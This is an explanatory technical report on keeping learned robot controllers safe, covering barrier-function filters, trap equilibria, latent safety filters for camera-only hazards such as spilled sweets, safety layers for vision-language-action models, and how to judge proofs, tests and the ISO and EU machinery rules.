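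The barrier reward scored an average of 7.2 across all the settings the team tried, compared with −2.3 for time to collision and −2.8 for distance. With the best settings for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, so the barrier reward's main advantage over time to collision was that it was easier to tune. A later filter would also have to change its actions less, by an average of 1.3% on the team's scale, compared with 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance.

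These experiments suggest a good way to combine barriers and penalties. A barrier can measure how unsafe an action is before the robot crashes. A penalty based on that measurement trains the policy to need fewer corrections, and a filter can correct the unsafe actions that remain. As long as the filter is sound, a badly chosen penalty weight then mainly affects how well the robot does its task.

### When a filter stops the robot short of its goal

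A filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot has to reach the origin of a flat floor, and a disc of radius 1 m, centred at (2, 0), is in the way. The robot controls its velocity directly, and at position (x, y) its policy proposes the velocity (−x, −y), which points straight at the goal.

At (3, 0), the robot is touching the far side of the disc. The policy proposes (−3, 0), and the barrier condition forbids any motion towards the disc. The nearest allowed velocity is (0, 0), so the robot stops. Moving sideways at 1 m/s would also be safe, but (0, 1) is 3.16 away from the proposal, while (0, 0) is 3 away. The robot is at an *undesired equilibrium*, a point other than the goal where the filtered robot stays at rest.

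In this example, the equilibrium is unstable. If something pushes the robot 1 mm sideways along the disc, it reaches a point where the surface is slightly slanted. The forward part of the proposal drives the robot along the slant at about 3 mm/s, away from the stopping point, while the sideways part pulls it back at 1 mm/s, so the robot moves away at about 2 mm/s and speeds up. After about four seconds it has cleared the disc and is heading for the goal. In practice, sensor noise alone would usually free it.

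Suppose the policy corrects sideways errors four times as strongly, so it proposes (−x, −4y). After the same push, the robot moves away at 3 mm/s but the policy pulls it back at 4 mm/s, so it returns to (3, 0), and the equilibrium is now a trap. In this example, that happens whenever the sideways correction is more than three times as strong as the forward one. With a flat wall, any sideways pull towards a goal behind it creates a trap, because the wall has no slant to help the robot escape.

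Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found a general condition for such traps. They studied robots that set their own velocity with a quadratic program combining a Lyapunov function and a barrier function, like the cruise control described earlier. The condition depends on the curve through the stopping point along which the Lyapunov function is constant. If this curve bends more sharply than the obstacle's surface, moving along the surface in either direction raises the Lyapunov function, and the robot returns to the stopping point. With the first policy's equally strong corrections, the curve is a circle of radius 3 m around the goal. It bends less sharply than the disc, so the robot escapes.

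A robot can end up in a trap even if it starts far away. In a simulation by Reis and colleagues, a robot that started at (4, 4) got stuck behind an obstacle of radius 1.5 m centred at (0, 3). To prevent this, they rotate the Lyapunov function as the robot approaches an obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal never points straight into the surface. They proved that this removes the equilibria on the boundary for the class of barrier functions they studied, and the robot reached the goal in their simulations.

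Training with the filter can also help. A robot stuck behind the disc makes no progress and earns little reward. If it proposes a sideways move while exploring, the filter allows it, and the algorithm can learn that going round the disc earns more reward. A policy cannot learn this if the filter is added only after training.

#### Removing traps by optimisation

If the robot's velocity depends continuously on its position alone, no policy can remove every undesired equilibrium around an obstacle. The robot passes on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so there must be starting points between them from which it does neither. Chen and colleagues explain that the best possible outcome around a single obstacle is one unstable equilibrium, which traps the robot from almost no starting points.

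Their 2026 method adjusts the policy and the filter together to try to achieve this outcome. It simulates the filtered robot from many starting points and measures how far the robot remains from the goal. It then changes the policy's correction strengths, the constant α, and how the filter measures the distance between actions. Each update also keeps the policy stable when there are no obstacles.

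Changing how the filter measures distance can free the robot at (3, 0). If the measure links forward and sideways motion, the filter may change the proposal (−3, 0) to (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 0), so the robot slides around the disc. Another equilibrium then exists elsewhere on the surface, but it may be unstable.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In a circular arena, the original controller created two undesired equilibria, one of them a trap, and training removed both. Around a single round obstacle, training turned a trap into an unstable equilibrium. With five oval obstacles in a box, it removed all three traps, and every simulated robot reached the goal. Chen and colleagues prove that the unfiltered policy is stable, but they show only in simulation that training eliminates the traps. All three simulations used a point robot that sets its own velocity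 and a policy that is linear in the robot's position. Extending the method to nonlinear robots and policies, such as a neural network controlling a car or a humanoid, remains future work.

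## Handling hazards that only a camera can see

The barrier functions described so far are formulas over quantities such as distance, speed and joint angle. Such a formula is hard to write for "don't spill the sweets" or "don't tear the bag", although anyone can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled or the bag has torn.

Some rules about everyday objects can be written as formulas. *Semantic constraints* depend on what the objects are as well as where they are. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a large language model to list these constraints, such as not moving a candle below a balloon, moving more slowly while holding a knife, and keeping a cup of water upright. They become limits on position, speed and tilt, which a barrier filter can enforce. A rule against holding a candle under a curtain would work the same way once a camera had located the curtain.

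An open bag of sweets is harder because the robot can't see where the sweets are inside it, and a model of how they move as the bag bends would be extremely difficult to write.

### Learning the hazard from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed *latent safety filters* for such hazards. An engineer builds one in four steps:

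1. **Learn a compact state and its dynamics.** One neural network, the *encoder*, turns camera images and the robot's own measurements into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Together they form a *world model*.
2. **Label failures.** People mark the recorded images that show a failure. A classifier learns from these labels to give each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure.
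3. **Compute a safety value.** As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, V(z) is the smallest margin ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible:

   V(z) = min { ℓ(z), highest V(next z) that any action can achieve }

A latent state has too many dimensions for a grid, so reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates V and also produces a fallback policy.
4. **Override the policy.** Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V at that state is at or below a small threshold, the robot follows the fallback policy instead.

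The third step lets the filter act before anything has visibly gone wrong. In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not topple. In a recorded failure, the classifier detected a problem only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The team tested the filter on a policy whose reward already included a penalty for toppling blocks. They compared the filter with SQRL, another filter, which estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a set limit. The table gives results from 50 runs per method.

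| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had only four fewer failures than the better risk filter, a difference that could be due to chance. It is clearer that the risk filter is sensitive to its limit, since halving the limit left most runs unfinished.

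The team then had a real Franka arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the bag spilled. To get a policy that would tend to spill, the team trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts of an open bag. With the filter, it spilled in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not hinder a second, well-trained policy.

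The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The encoder probably recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had never learned how they move. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid avoiding obstacles, with the filter running on an external graphics card.

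### Why a learned safety value makes a poor barrier function

The original filter either accepts the policy's action or replaces it completely. If the policy keeps trying to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter keeps stopping it and the robot stalls. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted the filter to make the smallest safe correction instead. Let Q(z, a) be the safety value if the robot takes action a in state z. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

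Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α [Q(z, safest action) − ε]

Here ε is a small allowance for learning errors, and α is the fraction of the safety margin that must remain after the action. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.925, if the safest action scores 0.65, the chosen action must score at least 0.605. The switching filter would accept a score of 0.05.

In theory, an exact safety value meets this condition throughout the viability kernel. A learned safety value can fail as a barrier function for two reasons.

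The first is the classifier, which learns from images that people label only as safe or failed. Its margin therefore stays almost constant across safe states and drops abruptly at a failure. A cart, for example, might score 1 at both 2 m and 0.2 m from the wall, then −1 after crashing. The safety value takes the same shape, so a gentle pull on the bag and a sharp tug may score almost the same until a spill is nearly unavoidable, which leaves the filter no basis for choosing the gentle pull.

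Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that the steepness of V is at most the steepness of ℓ multiplied by

max { 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

where γ is the discount factor and L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Halving the steepness of ℓ therefore halves the bound for V. The proof requires γL < 1. With the γ of 0.995 that the team used on the robot, L must be below about 1.005, and contact with objects can easily exceed that. The bound also shows only that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value, not that it is necessary, so the case for smoothing depends mainly on the experiments.

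To smooth the margin, the team trains the classifier with a penalty on the margin's slope at points between safe and failed latent states. The margin then falls gradually from one to the other, and the method needs no extra labels. In a simulated car test, the largest change in the margin from one step to the next fell from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) also favors a barrier over a classifier because the barrier's slope carries more information about the boundary.

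The second reason is the training data. Reinforcement learning normally estimates Q from the fallback policy's actions, and a policy trained only for safety may never grasp the bag. The filter would then have to score grasps and lifts that are rare in Q's training data. The team therefore takes half of the practice runs from the task policy. Without this change, the filter allowed erratic movements, and the bag spilled in 20% of trials of a scripted unsafe lift.

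LatentCBF cannot use a quadratic program because the world model is not linear in the action. Instead, it samples thousands of possible actions, discards those that fail the condition and picks the remaining action closest to the policy's. Scoring 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds.

#### Corrections instead of stalls

In the car simulation, LatentCBF's corrections averaged 1.1, which was 45% smaller than the 2.0 average for a switching filter with the same smoothed margin. The earlier method, a switching filter with the original margin, averaged 1.5, so LatentCBF's corrections were about 27% smaller than that method's.

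The stronger evidence comes from tests with the real arm and the Skittles bag. The team used a policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations and chose three starting positions. The policy usually acted unsafely from the first position and safely from the second, and could do either from the third. The table shows how often the robot lifted the bag without a spill in 20 trials from each position and across all 60.

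| Filter | Unsafe start | Safe start | Mixed start | All: lifted safely | All: stalled | All: spilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Switching, smoothed margin | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Barrier, original margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill. The switching filter turned spills into stalls, so the robot completed the task no more often than it did without a filter. Using the barrier condition without smoothing the margin gave no improvement either. Combining the barrier condition with a smoothed margin doubled the success rate. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of trials from the mixed start, where its corrections sometimes moved the arm into positions that the policy had not learned to handle.

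### What the guarantee now rests on

The latent filters above have no proof of safety, unlike a barrier filter with known dynamics. An error in the encoder, the world model, the classifier or the safety value can make a dangerous action look safe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy note that even an exact solution would be only as trustworthy as the recordings and failure labels from which the networks learned.

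They showed the effect of a gap in the data by training a car's world model only on driving straight and turning left. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error was cautious, but a filter whose world model has never seen a spill may treat dangerous states as safe. The labels matter just as much, because the filter will let the robot tear bags if nobody marks torn bags as failures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new constraint with an image while the robot is in use.

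An encoder can also make a filter too cautious. It learns to help predict the next latent state, so it may discard a detail that matters only for safety. A safe state and an unsafe one can then have the same latent state, and the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells to measure how much safe and unsafe actions overlap. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions in the data share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions to catch every unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, an encoder trained separately on safety labels had the least overlap of three designs. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

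The team set each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses unsafe actions held back from training. With 199 such actions and a target of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest danger score among them. The filter then has at most a 5% chance of accepting a new unsafe action, even if the classifier is poor. Like the error margins that Kushwaha and Biron measured, this bound covers only one action at a time and may not hold if the robot's behaviour changes.

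### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

A world model can make absurd predictions about scenes it has never encountered. In an example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a model with no data on cars entering a certain obstacle predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, leaving out disagreement due to ordinary randomness. It then replaces the margin with

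min { ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

where u is the disagreement, u_max a threshold and κ a scaling constant. Too much disagreement makes the margin negative, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations just as it does from spills.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real arm replayed 50 recorded Jenga moves that had brought down the tower.

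Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on familiar data, which limits how often the filter flags a familiar scene as unfamiliar. The calibration does not limit how often the filter misses a dangerous scene.

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch that made it 50% faster than in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and the car with UNISafe crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the sensors show a moment later. As the errors grow, it checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, the filter intervenes if a state within the range has a value of 0.1, even if the predicted state has a value of 0.3.

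They tested this on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 replays of recorded movements across four filters. When the arm jerked the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented most failures. When the images arrived ten steps late, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many failing runs as the new one. However, the new filter can respond only after its predictions start to go wrong, while disagreement between networks can give a warning beforehand. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains the filter to handle harmful prediction errors.

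### Safety for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into robot motion. Engineers can add a barrier layer to a finished VLA or train the VLA itself to be safer.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *VLSA*, with a system called AEGIS. A separate vision-language model identifies the obstacle in the scene most likely to get in the way. A detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and uses a barrier filter to keep them apart. The filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

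The team tested AEGIS on π0.5, a widely used VLA, in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The table gives results for the four groups of tasks when the robot could both move and rotate its hand.

| Tasks | No collision: VLA alone | No collision: with AEGIS | Completed: VLA alone | Completed: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
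| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions usually helped the robot finish, because a knocked-over obstacle can hide the target, but completion fell on long tasks. The completion figures include runs with collisions.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle, yet almost a third of episodes had a collision. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the obstacle. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object or the detector misplaced the obstacle. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can make the obstacle look too small. Some collisions may also have involved the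 rest of the arm, which the filter does not cover.

SafeVLA (2025) takes the second approach, using a Lagrangian method to train the VLA to keep its average cost below a limit. It has the weaknesses described earlier, including oscillation and occasional serious violations. SafeDojo (2026) also trains with a cost limit, but inside a world model, so the robot does not have to try dangerous actions in the real world.

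In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) replace the constant trade-off between reward and cost with a learned safety value. Training improves only task performance where this value indicates that the robot can stay safe, and only safety elsewhere. To avoid labelling every image by hand, they have a vision-language model rate each one on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They calibrate these ratings with a single label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, ShieldVLA reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

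These results do not show which approach is safer, because Hu and colleagues compared AEGIS only with VLAs that had no safety training, and ShieldVLA's tests used different tasks and measures. In practice, a barrier layer can be added to a finished VLA, but it only handles hazards that it can locate and describe geometrically. Training can cover anything that a person or a model can label, but ShieldVLA then runs without a filter.

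An engineer can combine safety training with the barrier layer, and the training may also reduce a problem Hu and colleagues observed with that layer. After AEGIS steered the arm around an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher than in almost all of the VLA's training data, and the VLA then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. Hu and colleagues recommend adding training data from such positions.

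## Judging whether the robot is safe enough

Whoever decides whether a robot may work near people often has to rely on a claim such as "provably safe" or "no collisions in 300 runs". These claims mean different things and need different evidence.

| Claim | What it promises | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Proof under stated assumptions | No failures while the assumptions hold | Every assumption, with a measurement to support it |
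| High-probability bound | Failures are rarer than a stated figure | What the figure counts (a step, a run or all of training), and data from the conditions of use |
| Limit on average cost | The average over many runs stays within a budget | The cost of every run, including the worst |
| Test record | Few or no failures in past runs | The number of runs, how the testers chose them, every failure, and the software version |

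A proof isn't automatically the strongest evidence that a robot is safe enough. The proof for the AEGIS barrier layer, for example, does not apply when the system picks out the wrong object.

### What a clean test record is worth

If a robot fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and one that fails more often has an even lower chance. A reviewer who sees 300 clean runs can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs support a failure rate below 3/n at that confidence level.

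| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 5.7 years |

These figures apply only if no run fails. With one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the engineer would need about 470 runs to support a limit of 1%. The test also rejects many robots that meet the target. A robot that fails in 0.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so the engineer needs a robot much better than the target to be fairly sure of passing.

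Testing many policies and picking one that passes weakens the evidence that it is safe. If a team trains 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs and tests each one 300 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one will show no failures. The reviewer should therefore ask how many policies the team tested and require new test runs of the one it chose.

The test runs also have to resemble the conditions the robot will work in. If the cart does all 300 runs in one aisle while the floor is dry, the result applies only to that aisle when it is dry. On the wet floor described earlier, the same cart might crash every time.

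Testing alone is rarely a practical way to show a failure rate below one in a million. Ten robots working day and night would need about seven months, and a change to the policy would mean starting the tests again. A thousand simulated robots could finish in two days even at real-time speed, but that result would only put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

### What a proof leaves to test

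A safety proof lets testers check a few assumptions instead of waiting for rare crashes. The proof for the cart's corrected barrier function, for example, assumes braking of at least 1.6 m/s², a delay of at most 50 milliseconds and a sensor that overestimates the distance by at most 0.1 m, all of which testers can measure.

Suppose 50 braking tests average 2 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². The assumed minimum of 1.6 m/s² is then a comfortable eight standard deviations below the average. If the 50 runs had recorded only whether the cart crashed, they could show only that the failure rate is probably below about 6%, even if none crashed. The braking measurements are more informative because each one shows how far the cart's braking exceeded the assumed minimum.

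No number of tests on a dry floor can show how the brakes work on a wet one, so testers have to look for the conditions most likely to break each assumption, such as a full load, worn brakes or glare on a camera. They should also test the finished program, because the proof covers the equations and the program may not implement them correctly. One way is to replace the policy with one that always drives at the wall, and start the robot from many distances and speeds.

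### Questions for each mechanism

When judging a barrier function h, the reviewer should first check what it leaves out, such as the forearm or a load that sticks out in front. The reviewer should then check whether the motors can deliver the required action in every state of the safe set, and what the robot does when the filter finds no solution. If h is a neural network, the reviewer also needs to know whether someone verified it over the whole safe set or only tested it at sampled states.

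A Lyapunov certificate applies to a particular set of starting states. The cart's certificate covers starts from rest up to 2 m from its mark, so it offers no assurance if workers sometimes leave the cart 3 m away. The assurance also depends on whether the proof included the motor limits and the pushes that the robot will meet at work, and on whether there is an obstacle, such as a shelf, inside the covered region.

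For a predictive filter, most of the questions are about the end of the plan, where another controller takes over in the terminal set. The reviewer should check that this controller has been tested on the real machine. The reviewer should also ask what happens if the solver misses its deadline, whether the filter is allowed to break limits in exchange for a penalty, and who supplies the predictions of where people will walk.

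A penalty-trained policy has no separate safety mechanism to inspect, so its test record is the main evidence that it is safe. The reviewer should check that the tested policy is the one that will run on the robot, not a version that was later retrained with a different reward. The reviewer should also check whether the testers searched for failures or only sampled ordinary runs. If a crash could injure someone, there should be a way to stop the robot that does not depend on the policy.

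### Warning signs in the logs

Many problems show up in a robot's logs before they cause an accident.

| Signal | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The filter finds no solution | The limits conflict or the motors are too weak, and the guarantee does not apply at that moment |
| Corrections become larger or more frequent | The policy, the workplace or the machine has changed |
| Prediction errors exceed the assumed bound | The model is wrong, so the proof no longer covers the robot |
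| The solver misses its deadline | The robot is relying on an old plan or a fallback |

Suppose the cart brakes fully from 2 m/s. If its brakes can slow it at 1.6 m/s² or more, its speed should be 1.84 m/s or less a tenth of a second after they respond. If the logged speed at that point is 1.86 m/s, the brakes slowed the cart at only 1.4 m/s². The cart may still have stopped well short of the wall, but somebody should take it out of service or lower its speed limit until a mechanic has checked the brakes.

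The right response to an error that exceeds its bound depends on the kind of bound. If a proof assumes that an error never exceeds 0.1 m, one larger error invalidates the assumption. If the bound is meant to cover 95% of errors, a robot that makes ten predictions a second should have about 30 errors a minute above it, and only a clearly higher rate is a warning.

An engineer can get similar warnings for a policy without a filter by running a filter in the background, without letting it change any commands, and recording how often it would have intervened.

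### How far a robot must stay from a person

Industrial safety rules already contain something close to a barrier function. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot has to stop before a person can reach it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that ISO 10218-2:2025 now includes this method, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification calculates the *protective separation distance* as

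S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Suppose the cart carries an industrial arm along a fixed rail towards a person at 2 m/s. It starts braking at 2 m/s² a tenth of a second after the sensor detects a problem. If the system does not measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks while the robot reacts (0.1 s) and stops (1 s) | 1.76 m |
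| v_r T_r | How far the robot travels before it brakes | 0.20 m |
| B | Braking distance | 1.00 m |
| C | Allowance for an arm stretched out ahead of the legs that the scanner detects | 0.85 m |
| Z | Errors in the positions of the person and the robot | 0.15 m |
| S | Total | 3.96 m |

For a wall, the same cart needed 1 m. The largest part of the increase comes from the person's own movement.

With these numbers, the rule d ≥ S is the same as h ≥ 0 for the function

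h = d − 1.16 − 0.9v − 0.25v²

A simple monitor lets the robot continue at 2 m/s until h reaches zero, when the person is 3.96 m away, and then stops it. A barrier filter with α = 2 already brakes the robot at 0.8 m/s² when an approaching person is 5 m away, so the robot slows more gently and may avoid a full stop if the person turns aside. If the person keeps approaching after the robot has stopped, h keeps falling and braking can't prevent it, so the filter has to treat standstill as safe.

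The two also differ in how reliable the equipment has to be. According to IBF Solutions, a protective stop is rated *performance level d* by default, which ISO 13849-1 defines as less than one dangerous failure per million hours. One robot would have to run without failure for about 340 years to show this. Engineers instead calculate the figure from component failure rates and the circuit layout, and follow a controlled development process to limit software errors. A barrier filter on an ordinary computer has no such rating, even if its mathematics is correct. It is therefore sensible to let the filter handle everyday corrections and keep a rated monitor as a backup.

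Under *power and force limiting*, the standard allows some robots to touch people if the pressure and force stay below set limits, so a barrier that constrains only distance would be the wrong test.

### Where the robot standards stand

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application. A certificate for an arm therefore does not show that the arm is safe with a blade attached.

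The 2011 edition required level d for safety-related control functions in general. The new Part 2 gives each function its own default, such as level c for an emergency stop, and a designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment. These levels apply to safety functions, so a learned policy can choose the arm's motions as long as suitably rated functions can limit the arm's speed and stop it.

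On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover. But the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, and the standards need a new listing to have the same effect under the Regulation. In April 2026, the European Commission (2026) was still analysing which existing standards it could list again.

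Existing safety standards do not fully cover humanoids and other balancing robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance actively. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a committee draft. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a separate part will cover how to integrate these robots into an application. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* project page.

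Balancing robots need their own rules partly because cutting the power may make them fall. An emergency stop on an ordinary robot arm can end with the motors off, but a reviewer assessing a humanoid has to ask how the robot gets from mid-stride to a stable position and how far away people must be meanwhile.

### What European law requires of learned controllers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within its defined task and movement space and to be correctable at all times. The machine must also record data on its software's safety decisions and keep them for one year, so that the manufacturer can show an authority that the machine complies. The regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

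The limits of a safety function must come from the manufacturer's risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot that adapts its own α could therefore comply only if the manufacturer has established that every value α might take is safe. If somebody later retrains the robot in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and the change creates a hazard that requires significant new protective measures, that person must arrange a new conformity assessment.

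The European Union requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Its reasons include data dependency and opacity, and it exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A barrier filter that keeps learning during operation would need this assessment, but a learned policy behind a fixed, hand-written filter probably would not, provided the policy performs no safety function itself.

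It is unclear whether a neural safety filter counts as self-evolving if it was trained in advance and then frozen, because it no longer learns but nobody programmed its behaviour directly. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a system trained before deployment can still count if its design lets it adapt on the basis of that training. This is one company's interpretation. The Commission is preparing official guidance, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. Until it does, a manufacturer with a frozen neural filter should ask an assessment body before settling on a design.

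Under the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it would have added a second set of requirements. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in the meantime, although there are no harmonised standards for AI under it yet. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act instead.

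Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's high-risk rules for other products also start on 2 August 2028, so the delay is not unique to machinery. But their example exposes a weakness in the Machinery Regulation, which requires safety logs only for showing compliance to an authority. A buyer who wants to investigate near misses should write access to those logs into the contract.
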